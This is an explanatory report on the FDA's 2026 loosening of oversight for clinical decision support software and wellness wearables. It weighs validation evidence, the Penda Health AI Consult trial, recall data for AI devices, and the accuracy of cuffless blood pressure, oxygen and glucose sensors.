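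Goodman and Morgan's other objection is that they expect researchers to depend on companies' willingness to share data. To find out whether a tool is safe, researchers need to know what it recommended, what the doctor did and what happened to the patient, and companies will hold much of this information. Without independent research, they argue, careful review may not happen until patients have been harmed. They think companies would suffer too, and compare them with the self-driving taxi firm Waymo, whose cars they consider probably safer overall than human drivers but still not trusted enough by the public. A large hospital could reduce this dependence by writing data access into its contract with the vendor, but a small practice has less bargaining power.

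The journalist Jennifer Bresnick points out in Digital Health Insights' *FDA narrows scope of regulatory oversight for wearables, clinical decision support* (2026) that software relying on medical records can fail because the records are often out of date or incomplete. A program that checks for drug interactions, one of the FDA's examples of non-device CDS, can't warn about a drug prescribed at another hospital if nobody entered it in the patient's record. Bresnick goes too far in saying that every element of a patient's data has to be perfect. FDA review would not correct the records, although a reviewer could ask how the software handles gaps in them.

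The AMA has asked for better evidence but has not asked the FDA to reverse the CDS guidance. *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* (Henry, 2026) describes a council report for the AMA's June 2026 meeting, which found that AI's long-term effect on patient outcomes was still unknown and that regulators did not require transparency. Delegates voted to work with specialty societies, regulators and developers on standards for evaluating and validating AI decision support, according to the AMA.

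The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, criticised the January wellness guidance more directly in a *JAMA* essay. He argued that the evidence a product needs should depend on what it does as well as what its maker claims, according to Henry's *It's time to rethink how wellness apps, devices are regulated*. That principle would also suit clinical software, because the data a program uses and the urgency of a decision are poor guides to how much harm a wrong answer can do.

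Other physicians had wanted the FDA to loosen its policy. Scott Gottlieb, a doctor and former FDA commissioner, argued in a 2025 essay for AEI, a free-market think tank, that the agency's recent policies had created new uncertainty for AI tools that could help doctors interpret large amounts of clinical data. In a 2026 AMA survey, 81 per cent of physicians reported using AI in their professional work, about twice the 2023 figure, according to JUCM's *AMA Doubles Down on Limits For Artificial Intelligence*. That shows demand for the technology, but doctors who use AI to draft letters may still want someone to test software that recommends drugs.

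### What validation involves

One good result on one set of records is not enough to validate clinical software.

The developer first needs independent data from patients whose records it did not use to build the software, preferably at other hospitals. The share of flags that are right can change a lot between settings even if the software behaves in the same way. Suppose a program flags 90 per cent of patients who have a disease and correctly clears 90 per cent of those who don't. In a specialist clinic where 200 of every 1,000 patients have the disease, it raises 260 flags and 180 of them are right. In a family practice where 20 of every 1,000 have it, it raises 116 flags and only 18 are right. A family doctor who trusts the specialist clinic's results will send many healthy people for tests.

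The developer also has to check accuracy within subgroups. A program that is right for 950 of 1,000 patients may be right for 873 of the 900 in the majority group but only 77 of the other 100. Its error rate would then be 5 per cent overall and 23 per cent in the smaller group.

Even an accurate program may not help patients, because doctors may ignore the information it provides or already know it. The most direct test is a prospective trial in which some clinicians use the software, others don't, and researchers compare their patients' outcomes. Reiter (2026), in *AI in Healthcare*, argues that benchmarks and test sets can filter out really bad systems but cannot identify good ones. Stanford Medicine (2026), announcing a report on the state of clinical AI, similarly says that many claims of "superhuman" performance rest on narrow benchmarks or controlled tests that leave out the uncertainty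 and incomplete information of everyday care.

Such trials are rare. Jenna Wiens of the University of Michigan and Anna Goldenberg of the University of Toronto wrote in *Nature Medicine* in April 2026 that most research measures how algorithms perform on past or tightly controlled data, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Viewpoint*. They think research funding is partly to blame, because it can reward novelty and accuracy scores more than evidence that patients benefit.

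Finally, someone has to keep checking the software, because changes in medical practice can make it less accurate, a problem called drift. The software in the FDA's cardiovascular example relies partly on BNP, a hormone that indicates heart strain. Sacubitril, a heart failure drug, also raises BNP by slowing its breakdown. If a developer built its score from patients who were not taking sacubitril, the score could overstate the risk for those who are, and it would become less accurate as more doctors prescribed the drug.

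The January guidance covers much less than this. It only recommends disclosure, which the health law firm Frier Levitt says should cover the software's intended use, patient population, required inputs and validation. A developer that has tested its software only on old records from one hospital can apparently comply by saying so. The doctor then knows the evidence is weak but still has to decide whether to trust each recommendation.

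### Who is left to test the software?

The developer is the obvious candidate to evaluate the software because it has the data and knows the product. But it also has a commercial interest in the result, and the FDA does not check its work before sale when the software is under enforcement discretion.

When the FDA doesn't review a tool, Bresnick expects health care organisations to take on the job of vetting vendors, understanding their data science and monitoring results, which many already find difficult. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, published voluntary guidance on this. They recommend that hospitals put someone in charge of AI, assess tools for risk and bias, train staff, and monitor performance after a tool goes into use. In October 2026, the AMA added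 a governance framework for AI agents, which carry out tasks with less supervision. Vaidya (2026) writes in *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare* that industry groups are working on such guidance because there is no federal regulation.

Hospitals do not seem confident that they can oversee AI tools alone. Organisations that answered a federal request for information wanted the health department to support AI governance and help them evaluate tools (Olsen, 2026, *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information*).

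The sepsis model sold by Epic, a large supplier of electronic records, shows why local testing matters. Epic released the model without FDA clearance, and hospitals across the country adopted it. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on their own hospital's patients and found that it missed 67 per cent of those with sepsis while raising alerts for 18 per cent of all admitted patients. Epic's own figures had looked much better, and it took a research hospital to discover the difference. The January guidance would not exempt this model, because a sepsis alarm is too urgent to meet Criterion 4.

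Few hospitals could repeat that exercise. Suppose a rural hospital buys software whose maker says it catches 90 per cent of cases of some disease. The hospital sees 30 patients with the disease in a year, and the software catches 24 of them, or 80 per cent. Software that really caught 90 per cent of cases would do that badly or worse about 7 per cent of the time by chance, so after a year of careful counting, the hospital still can't be sure whether the maker's claim is false. A practice with three doctors and no data analyst probably won't count at all, so in some places nobody tests the software.

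Several hospitals could pool their results to solve the problem of small numbers. They would need to use the same version of the software and record errors in the same way, and the vendor would have to let them share their findings.

### An AI assistant in Kenyan clinics

The largest body of evidence on clinicians using a language model in ordinary practice comes from Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often work without a doctor to consult.

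Penda's first AI assistant, introduced in February 2024, gave feedback only when an officer clicked a button, according to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025). The later version, AI Consult, reads the notes as the officer types and interrupts if it detects a possible mistake. In a study of 39,849 visits to 15 clinics, officers with AI Consult made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than those without it. AI Consult runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o model, and OpenAI was a partner in the study.

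NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes one case, a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. The clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold until the AI tool displayed a yellow box recommending a heart check because his heart rate was high. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a congenital heart defect. Njeri said she would otherwise have sent him home.

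A randomised trial then tested whether patients were better off with AI Consult (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). The researchers assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool between April and July 2025. They enrolled 9,691 patients and followed them for 14 days. Experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed.

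Treatment failed for 2.2 per cent of patients whose officers had the assistant and 2.0 per cent of the others, but the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At the busiest clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the assistant and 401 saw one without. After Agweyu and colleagues adjusted for the clinic and the officer, the estimate favoured AI, although the difference could still be due to chance. In the table, a ratio below 1 means that the outcome was less likely with AI Consult.

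| Outcome | Adjusted odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 0.77 | 0.55 to 1.08 |
| Death or hospital admission | 0.77 | 0.30 to 1.94 |
| Appropriate diagnosis recorded | 1.74 | 1.28 to 2.36 |
| Appropriate treatment plan recorded | 1.71 | 1.25 to 2.34 |
| Correct antibiotic use | 0.86 | 0.48 to 1.55 |
| New diagnosis of high blood pressure | 0.85 | 0.67 to 1.08 |

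The assistant clearly improved what officers wrote down, but whether it improved patient outcomes is much less clear. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that its effect was between 13 fewer treatment failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

One explanation is that most primary care patients recover whatever the officer does, so there was little room for improvement. Another is that software that comments on notes may improve the notes more than the care. If an officer adds a missing symptom after a prompt, reviewers who read the record will rate it higher. The second explanation, if right, also casts some doubt on the error reductions in the first study, since better documentation accounted for part of them.

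The trial unexpectedly found that officers often did not fully follow AI Consult's advice, rather than over-relying on it. Reviewers examined 1,000 cases in which the tool had raised a red alert, its most serious warning, and rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918 and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Officers followed the advice fully in only 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The reviewers considered the officer's decision unjustified in 716 cases.

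Most of those 716 must have been cases where the officer did not fully follow sound advice, because unsafe alerts and fully compliant officers were too few to account for the total. Doctors in laboratory experiments often trusted wrong advice, but the more common problem in these clinics was that officers disregarded good advice. Heavy workloads may explain both problems, since an officer with a full waiting room has little time to check a recommendation or act on it.

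Six patients in the trial died and 27 were hospitalized, and independent reviewers linked none of these events to AI Consult. But Agweyu and colleagues warn that the trial was too small to detect rare harms. If AI Consult seriously injured one patient in 5,000, about one such injury would be expected among the 4,693 patients in the AI group, and there could easily have been none. The researchers estimate that detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

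The assistant cost about 4 US cents per patient, while spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents. Neither figure includes the cost of building and maintaining the system.

The results could be better or worse in American clinics, which differ from Penda's. American doctors have more training than clinical officers, so they may have less to gain. Penda already audited its clinics, reviewed officers' work and gave them regular feedback. A clinic that buys a similar product without those checks can't assume that it would be as safe. The trial also excluded patients who needed emergency care, and three of its authors work for Penda. According to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, the Gates Foundation funded the trial, and the researchers say that the findings need testing in richer countries.

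### How much does FDA review protect patients?

Studies of AI devices the FDA has authorised suggest that premarket review requires less evidence than many patients would expect. Review may therefore not have caught the bad software that critics of the January guidance assume it would have.

Nearly all of these devices reached the market through the 510(k) route, which requires a company to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* points out that this route does not require prospective testing on people. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices cleared up to 2023. The FDA's public summaries described a study for just over half of them, and only six of those studies were randomised trials. The summaries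 reported participants' demographics for 31 devices and included a bias assessment for 60.

Evidence that patients benefit is rarer still. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) searched for registered trials of all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025 and found trials for 34. In 28 of the 34, the main measure was diagnostic accuracy or some other stand-in for patients' health. Only three measured outcomes such as death, serious illness or quality of life. Companies sponsored 32 of the 34.

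These numbers are probably too low. Abulibdeh and colleagues searched for trial numbers in the FDA's summaries and for device names in the medical literature, so they could have missed trials that university researchers ran after a device went on sale. But even if there were several times as many trials, most devices would still have none.

Weak evidence before sale may lead to problems afterwards. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps* links 60 of 950 AI devices to 182 recall events, most commonly caused by errors in diagnosis or measurement, MedTech Dive reported. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and devices without clinical validation were more likely to be recalled. Tinglong Dai of Johns Hopkins University, a co-author, told the publication that the "vast majority" of recalled devices had not been through clinical trials. The same is true of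 devices that were not recalled, so his point alone does little to show that a lack of trials leads to recalls.

In *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the American Hospital Association advised hospital leaders to watch for such gaps. But a health department spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department was "not able to confirm" the study's numbers.

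A later statistical analysis makes the link between testing and recalls look less certain. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 903 devices, 43 of which had been recalled by August 2024.

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
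| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

On these figures, devices without a study were three times as likely to be recalled. But devices also differ in other ways that affect recalls, and companies recalled 12.1 per cent of products that combined software with hardware but only 2.1 per cent of standalone software. After accounting for such differences, Ren and colleagues estimated that a typical device with no reported safety problems had a 3.7 per cent chance of being recalled within a year if it had a clinical study and a 4.9 per cent chance if it did not. The margins of error overlap almost completely, so clinical studies may prevent some recalls, but this analysis can't establish that they do.

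None of these studies compares reviewed software with unreviewed software, the comparison that matters for the January guidance. About 78 per cent of the devices in Abulibdeh and colleagues' count are for radiology, and software that analyses images remains under FDA oversight. The figures are therefore only a rough guide to what FDA review would have added for a risk score or a program that recommends antibiotics.

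Doctors who use FDA-cleared AI usually have no proof that it improves patients' health, so exempting software from review rarely takes such proof away. This weakens one version of the critics' argument. The protections patients do lose are more modest. A company seeking clearance must define what its product is for, document its tests and show them to an outside reviewer who can keep the product off the market. After clearance, it must meet quality standards and report serious problems. A developer under enforcement discretion can do all of this voluntarily, but its competitors can save money by doing less.

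AI products would still need monitoring after sale, even with good evidence beforehand. Healthcare Brew cites a March 2025 review which found that AI programs with strong premarket results "frequently" do worse in varied clinical settings. Ren and colleagues found that the most common type of problem reported for the 43 recalled products was with how people used them, which affected 12. A review of the software alone might miss such problems because they appear only when busy people start using it.

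### Who hears about a failure?

If a regulated device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, its manufacturer must tell the FDA. Doctors and nurses can also submit reports voluntarily. The agency publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE, and enough similar reports can lead to a warning or a recall.

Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that non-device clinical decision support software is outside this system. Software under enforcement discretion is also outside it in practice. In both cases, a developer can fix a dangerous fault in the next update without telling the FDA, and hospitals that have not installed the update may never learn about the fault.

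Reporting is patchy even for regulated AI. Ren and colleagues found MAUDE reports for only 52 of the 903 devices they studied. For 22 of the 43 recalled devices, they found neither a MAUDE report nor a safety notice from the 18 European countries they searched. They may have missed some reports because they matched them by product and manufacturer name, but many recalls evidently began without a public report of a problem.

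Errors in decision support are especially hard to trace. A nurse can see when an infusion pump has stopped, but when software recommends the wrong drug and a doctor prescribes it, the medical record shows the prescription and may not show what was on the screen. By the time anyone investigates, the developer may have changed the software. A warning that wrongly failed to appear leaves even less evidence. Few reported injuries from unreviewed software would therefore be weak evidence that it is safe.

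The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI want hospitals to fill part of the oversight gap by reporting AI-related safety events voluntarily and confidentially. Confidentiality should make hospitals more willing to admit mistakes. But patterns will be visible only if enough hospitals report and some organisation combines the reports. Even then, no one can compel a developer of non-device software to respond.

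Better records would help with both research and reporting. Agweyu and colleagues could assess 1,000 of AI Consult's alerts because Penda's system stored the advice with a record of what the officer did next. An American hospital can ask its vendor for a similar log, although no FDA rule requires makers of non-device software to provide one.

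## How reliable are wellness wearables that skip FDA review?

On the day of the announcement, Fox Business asked Makary whether wearables outside FDA oversight give accurate measurements (*FDA commissioner says non-medical-grade wearable data exempt from regulation*). He answered that the market should decide for products not sold as medical grade, and that doctors could choose which ones to recommend. He argued that an FDA "rubber stamp" doesn't suit products that keep improving, but he did not want people changing their medicines because of an estimate.

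Experts the Associated Press interviewed at the Las Vegas show were warier. Marschall Runge, a professor of medical science at the University of Michigan, said that AI tools can promote biases and present false information as fact. Cindy Cohn of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said the gadgets were "not oracles", according to the AP report in Broadband Breakfast's *Dose of Uncertainty* (2026). Both were talking about AI health products in general and offered no evidence about a particular sensor. ConsumerAffairs reports that unnamed consumer and patient groups feared people would rely too heavily on wellness devices for medical guidance.

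Some doctors saw little to worry about. In *FDA signals softer stance on health devices* (Pratt, 2026), Jorge Nieva says the federal government does not need to regulate fitness trackers or sleep apps, and Thomas Kingsley describes the guidance as mostly a formal alignment with existing practice. That is fair for step counters, but not for blood pressure monitoring, over which the FDA had sent WHOOP a warning letter only six months earlier.

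The FDA judges whether a product is "low risk" mainly by whether it could cause physical injury. In an example about software that records workouts, the agency names inaccuracy as a risk but accepts it because the maker says nothing about disease. But inaccuracy is the main risk with a blood pressure reading.

### From reflected light to blood pressure

Most blood pressure wristbands shine light into the skin and measure how much comes back. Blood absorbs some of the light, so the reflection dims slightly with each heartbeat as the small vessels fill. This technique, called photoplethysmography, detects changes in blood volume, whereas an ordinary cuff squeezes the artery with a known pressure.

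Software has to infer blood pressure from the shape and timing of the pulse. High pressure stretches the arteries and makes them stiffer, which changes the pulse wave. But age also stiffens arteries and cold narrows them, so two people with similar pulse waves can have different blood pressures. With many products, the wearer therefore takes a few cuff readings first. The software links the wearer's pulse wave to those readings and uses them as a baseline to estimate later changes.

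A wristband calibrated with an inaccurate cuff can reproduce the cuff's errors, as Ali, Abu Salman and Cohen explain in *Disparities in Blood Pressure Measurement* (2026). They cite a trial in which a regular cuff overstated systolic pressure by about 20 millimetres of mercury (mmHg) in people who needed an extra-large one. Someone who needs an extra-large cuff but calibrates a wristband with a regular one may get inflated readings until they recalibrate with a cuff that fits. Slightly more than half of American adults with hypertension need a large or extra-large cuff.

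Movement is another problem, because it shifts both the sensor and the blood beneath it. A wrist cuff can also be off by 7 mmHg if the wrist is 10 centimetres above or below the heart, according to *Wearable Technology in Cardiology*. The pressure in the wrist itself changes with height, so this affects optical sensors too. WHOOP avoids much of the movement by measuring during sleep, but people sleep with their arms in different positions.

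Dark skin absorbs more light, which can weaken the sensor's signal. Ali and colleagues cite a 2026 study in Nigeria that found poor agreement with cuff readings, and more failed measurements among people with the darkest skin. That study's device didn't touch the skin, so the result doesn't show how badly wristbands perform, but it is a reason to test them on people with dark skin.

### What the validation studies found

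The usual standard for automatic blood pressure cuffs allows an average error of up to 5 mmHg and a standard deviation of up to 8 mmHg. A standard deviation of 8 mmHg means that about two thirds of errors typically fall within 8 mmHg of the average error.

*Wearable Devices in Cardiovascular Care* cites a review of 23 validation studies in which cuffless devices differed from a cuff by an average of 0.3 to 7.8 mmHg for systolic pressure and 0.2 to 8.6 mmHg for diastolic. These averages can hide large individual errors, because a wristband that reads 15 mmHg too high for half its users and 15 mmHg too low for the rest has an average error of zero.

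*Wearable, cuffless, and portable devices for blood pressure monitoring (2015–2025)* (Bustamante-Rodríguez, Ballena-Caicedo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 49 studies of people using such devices, 33 of them on cuffless devices other than rings and finger sensors. Some devices met accuracy criteria under specific conditions, but others failed in everyday use. One study concluded that the KC08 smartwatch was unsuitable for daily clinical practice. In emergency and intensive care, the VitalStream finger sensor had a standard deviation above 8 mmHg, and fewer than 85 per cent of its readings were within 10 mmHg of the reference. Hospital patients are a hard test, and a fitness band might do better on healthy sleepers. The reviewers did not grade the quality of the studies, and warn against assuming that one product's results apply to another.

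Calibration can also make a poor product look good. Suppose a company calibrates its wristband and tests it an hour later, while the volunteers are still sitting quietly. Their blood pressure has hardly changed, so software that repeated the calibration reading without using the sensor would pass. Tests therefore need to include changes in pressure. *Evaluation of Alysis-001 cuffless blood pressure estimation algorithm* (Hongyo, Hirayama and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison of waking and sleeping pressure as the main European test for automatic wearables. The FDA does not ask for this comparison, so a wellness company could apparently rely on the easier seated test.

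Heart specialists are cautious about cuffless blood pressure devices. The American Heart Association published *Cuffless Devices for the Measurement of Blood Pressure*, a scientific statement, on 11 December 2025, less than four weeks before the FDA's guidance. The statement describes potential advantages such as tracking pressure during sleep as still "theoretical". The association's *Top Things to Know* lists stable calibration and evidence linking readings to patients' outcomes among the research priorities. In *Cuffless Blood Pressure Monitoring Devices*, European cardiologists call the devices a promising innovation but also want validation designed for the technology. Ali and colleagues report that current guidelines recommend against relying on cuffless devices to diagnose or manage hypertension. The FDA's policy is consistent with that on paper, since a wellness product may not be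 intended for either purpose.

### Oxygen is easier to estimate, and glucose much harder

Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, changes colour when it picks up oxygen. An oximeter compares how much red and infrared light the blood absorbs and calculates oxygen saturation from the difference. Hospital oximeters usually shine the light through a fingertip, while a watch has to use the weaker reflection from the wrist.

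Skin tone can distort blood-oxygen readings even in hospitals. Sjoding and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2020 that when an oximeter read 92 to 96 per cent, a blood test showed oxygen saturation below 88 per cent in about 12 per cent of cases for Black patients and 4 per cent for white patients. In January 2025 the FDA proposed that makers of medical oximeters test them on more people with a wider range of skin tones. That proposal does not cover wellness products, which by the FDA's own examples include a portable product that monitors oxygen during exercise and hiking. A hiker who gets a falsely normal reading might keep climbing despite altitude sickness.

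Glucose is much harder for an optical sensor to detect than haemoglobin. A litre of blood contains roughly 150 grams of haemoglobin but only about 1 gram of glucose, which is colourless. Glucose absorbs some infrared light, but so do water, fat and protein. A small change in skin temperature or strap tightness can affect the signal more than a meal does. Established glucose monitors avoid this problem by using a thin sensor under the skin that reacts chemically with glucose. The American Diabetes Association recommends these monitors for people who use insulin.

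In February 2024 the FDA warned people not to use any smartwatch or ring that claims to measure glucose without piercing the skin, and said it had authorised none. The January 2026 policy nonetheless lets non-invasive wellness products report estimates of blood glucose. The two positions are compatible because the warning was mainly about people managing diabetes and the policy requires values that look clinical to be validated. But without a minimum standard, a company could call a glucose estimate validated even if it misses most of the rise after a meal.

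### How many users would a wristband mislead?

Suppose 1,000 people wear a blood pressure wristband. American guidelines count a systolic pressure of 130 or more as high. Nearly half of American adults have hypertension, but wearable owners are typically healthier and wealthier, according to a Rock Health survey cited in *More Americans own wearables, connected health devices* (Olsen, 2026). This example therefore assumes that 300 of the 1,000 have hypertension, 200 with a true systolic pressure of 135 and 100 with a true pressure of 150. Of the other 700, 300 are at 125 and 400 are at 115.

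Suppose also that each person's error is the same every day, as it might be after a bad calibration. Across people, the errors have an average of zero and a standard deviation of 8 mmHg. A user at 125 mmHg sees a high reading if her wristband reads at least 5 mmHg too high, which happens to about 27 per cent of people. The first row of the table adds up such cases. The other rows use different error sizes.

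| Average error | Standard deviation | Falsely reassured, of 300 with high pressure | Falsely alarmed, of 700 without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 mmHg | 54 | 92 |
| 5 mmHg too low | 8 mmHg | 103 | 34 |
| None | 12 mmHg | 72 | 144 |

The first two wristbands both meet the main limits for ordinary cuffs, although the full standard is stricter about errors that persist in the same person. The second misleads slightly fewer people but is probably more dangerous. Jessilyn Dunn, a biomedical engineer at Duke University, told Martinez that people often confirm an abnormal reading with an FDA-cleared device but may accept a normal one. She calls her evidence anecdotal, but the pattern makes sense. Someone who gets a false alarm may find the error as soon as they borrow a cuff, but someone who is falsely reassured can go years without finding out because hypertension often has no symptoms.

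False alarms still cause harm, because some of the 92 people in the first row will worry, book appointments and have tests they don't need. Ali and colleagues report that readings in a doctor's office are also falsely high for about 12 per cent of people without hypertension, as judged by 24-hour monitoring. If the doctor's errors are unrelated to the wristband's, about 11 of the 92 will get a falsely high reading in the office as well, and some may start treatment for hypertension they don't have.

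The same figures also support a case for wristbands. Office readings detect only 51 per cent of people with hypertension, so they would miss 147 of the 300, far more than the first wristband would. A wearable that matched that wristband's performance in daily life could find many people whose pressure is normal only at the doctor's, but a wellness company does not have to show that its product can do this.

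Apple's hypertension notification, which the FDA did review, detected about 41 per cent of people with hypertension and wrongly alerted about 8 per cent of the others in the company's validation study of more than 2,000 people. In a group of 1,000 people, 300 of them with hypertension, it would miss about 176 cases and wrongly alert about 54 of the other 700 people. Apple published these modest results, so a doctor can explain to a patient that the absence of an alert does little to rule out hypertension, whereas the maker of a wellness wristband can keep its results private.

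### When people use the readings for treatment

People being treated for high blood pressure can still consult a wristband labeled for wellness. Some were already using WHOOP's blood pressure feature to monitor their hypertension in 2025. Dunn said "disclaimers don't change the reality" that people use wearable data to guide medical decisions. Oura and WHOOP have also introduced services that let users share their data with health professionals, according to Martinez.

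Suppose the man's true systolic pressure is 138 while taking his tablets, but his wristband shows 122. He feels dizzy, assumes the dose is too strong and halves it. His pressure rises, but the wristband may not show it. Ali and colleagues explain that blood pressure drugs can change the blood vessels, and therefore the relationship between pulse wave and pressure that the calibration depends on. A wristband may therefore be least reliable just after someone changes a dose, which is when they most need an accurate reading.

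Mistakes with insulin can do harm much faster. If a woman with diabetes has a glucose level of 80 milligrams per decilitre but her watch shows 220, she may inject insulin to bring it down. Her glucose could fall low enough within hours to make her confused or unconscious. The glucose wearable in the FDA's microneedle example carries a warning against use by people with diabetes or pre-diabetes. The FDA's conditions for non-invasive sensors do not require such a warning, though it would be sensible to add one for glucose.

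### Are trends more useful than single readings?

Defenders of wearables often reply that a reading does not have to be exact if the trend is right. A physician quoted in the AMA's *What doctors want patients to know about health wearables*, speaking about wearables in general, says that a trend over time is usually much more useful than a single reading. He also says that motivated users tend to make changes in their lives. The FDA lets wellness products show trends and personal baselines, and compare them with sleep, exercise or stress.

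Averaging readings over many nights reduces random errors. If a wristband always reads 10 points too high, its owner could still learn that her blood pressure is lower in weeks when she drinks less alcohol. This works only if the wristband detects real changes, and the evidence on that is mixed. In *Continual Versus Occasional Blood Pressure (COOL-BP) in Remote Hypertension Management*, patients wore a bracelet made by Aktiia and also measured their pressure at home with a cuff. The two methods agreed well on changes after a medication adjustment, but few patients had one. An independent evaluation described by Bustamante-Rodríguez and colleagues found that an Aktiia bracelet had trouble capturing both the normal fall in pressure at night and changes caused by medication.

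The FDA has cleared Aktiia's monitor, so these doubts concern a product that went through review. Less thoroughly tested products may do better or worse. Slow drift in a sensor's accuracy between calibrations can also look like a trend in blood pressure. If a wearer's readings fall for four weeks and then jump on the day she recalibrates, drift probably caused the fall.

Most patients in the COOL-BP study preferred the bracelet to a cuff, which is a benefit if it means they measure more often. It is reasonable to take a cuff reading when the trend on a wellness wristband changes, but a steady trend is not a good reason to skip one.

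### Can the market decide?

Makary's argument would be stronger if buyers could judge how accurate these devices are. People can tell whether a watch is comfortable and how long its battery lasts, but not whether its blood pressure estimate is 12 mmHg too low. Doctors can't tell either unless somebody publishes test results. Independent researchers test some products, as they did the KC08, but usually after people have bought them, and a software update can make the findings out of date. Ali and colleagues note that even regulatory clearance does not guarantee appropriate clinical validation, which gives Makary's "rubber stamp" remark some support but is also a reason to ask for better tests, whoever checks them.

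Two papers in *JAMA* suggest that low-risk digital products for consumers may need more scrutiny, according to RAPS's *Experts question need for more regulatory scrutiny of digital wellness devices*. One is by Gregory Curfman, and the other is *The Need to Avoid a Regulatory Gray Zone in Digital Wellness* (2026), an essay by the AMA's John Whyte.

Whyte compares wellness technology with dietary supplements. A 1994 law let supplement makers claim, for example, that a pill improves memory without proving it to the standard required of drugs. The labels carry disclaimers, but studies suggest that people may still assume that someone has validated the product. Henry reports that Whyte fears precise-looking numbers from a wearable will have the same effect. The comparison is good on disclaimers but too pessimistic about verification, because a blood pressure wristband, unlike a memory pill, can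 be checked at home in a few minutes with a decent cuff.

He does not want the FDA to treat every wellness product as a medical device. Products that only encourage healthy habits could stay as they are, while those that give users insights about their own physiology or influence whether they seek care would need better evidence. He suggests independent testing, standard disclosure of the evidence, closer monitoring of widely used products, and labels that distinguish consumer experience from clinical trials.

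Duke engineers Sullivan, Shlesinger and colleagues (2026) reached similar conclusions in *Unaddressed implications of the FDA's 2026 guidance on wellness devices*. They object to the word "validated" because a company can use it without meeting any minimum standard for the number or diversity of people tested or the independence of the testers. They also want products to tell users when the FDA has not evaluated their measurements.

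The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *The Digital Revolution Is Already on Your Wrist* defends the policy by arguing that sending every wellness wearable through the full device process would cause substantial costs and delays. Whyte and the Duke group propose something lighter, which this argument does not address. A company that has validated its wristband already knows how many people it tested, how large the errors were and, if it checked, how the results varied with skin tone. Publishing those figures would cost little and would give buyers in Makary's market something to judge by. The FDA would have to make clear that publishing them does not count as a claim of clinical accuracy, because such a claim would end the product's wellness status.

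### Privacy

Some critics also raised privacy concerns about the January policy. Bloomberg Government's *FDA Eases Wellness Device Regulation, But Marketing Is Still Key* (2026) points out that many products that collect sensitive biometric data now fall outside FDA review. Cohn told the Associated Press that the federal health privacy law, HIPAA, does not cover information that consumer devices collect, and that companies could sell it or use it to train AI models. Some makers at the show denied doing this. Sylvia Kang, whose company Mira sells a hormone tracker, said the company does not share users' data with anyone.

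The policy did not create this gap, because FDA review mainly concerns safety and effectiveness and does not govern who may buy a user's data. But if more people wear sensors that estimate their blood pressure every night, companies will hold more medical-looking data that HIPAA does not protect.

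## Does the policy cover generative AI and health chatbots?

Makary presented the January guidances as AI policy, but neither document mentions generative AI, the kind of AI most people knew at the time. Generative AI produces new text or other content and includes the large language models behind chatbots. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) calls the CDS document "silent on AI", which is true except for one passing reference to "AI/ML techniques".

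The policy's silence on generative AI does not exclude it. The four criteria concern the data that software uses, the people it advises and whether they can check its advice, so a language model can qualify on the same terms as a simple calculator. But the FDA wrote its examples with narrower products in mind than a chatbot that will answer almost any question.

### A language model that drafts radiology reports

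The CDS guidance comes close to describing generative AI in one example, software that turns a radiologist's findings into a draft report with a diagnosis. STAT News' *FDA Announces Sweeping Changes to Oversight of Wearables, AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) reports that this appears to be a generative AI tool. It also quotes Gary Weissman of the University of Pennsylvania, who develops clinical AI and studies its regulation, as saying it is "unclear how generative AI systems fit into this framework".

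A language model could qualify. It passes Criterion 1 if it reads only the radiologist's words, not the scan, and Criterion 2 because the FDA counts a radiology report as medical information. Naming a single diagnosis fails Criterion 3, but the FDA tolerates that when only one option is clinically appropriate. To pass Criterion 4, the software must give the radiologist enough time and information to check the draft.

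The condition on sources is harder for a language model to meet. The FDA still oversees software that relies on information nobody can verify as coming from well-understood and accepted sources. A language model is trained on a mixture of text, and even its developer usually can't tell which parts led to a given diagnosis. A developer could make the model search a fixed set of guidelines and cite the passage it used, which would be much closer to what the FDA describes. The model would still depend on its general training to interpret the passage, and the guidance does not address whether that matters.

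Covington reads the example as a sign that the FDA is open to AI that writes clinical documents, but it sees an unresolved overlap with administrative support software. The statute excludes such software separately, without requiring it to meet the four criteria, and the FDA has previously put some documentation software in this category. An AI scribe that only records a consultation may belong there too, but one that adds a diagnosis probably does not.

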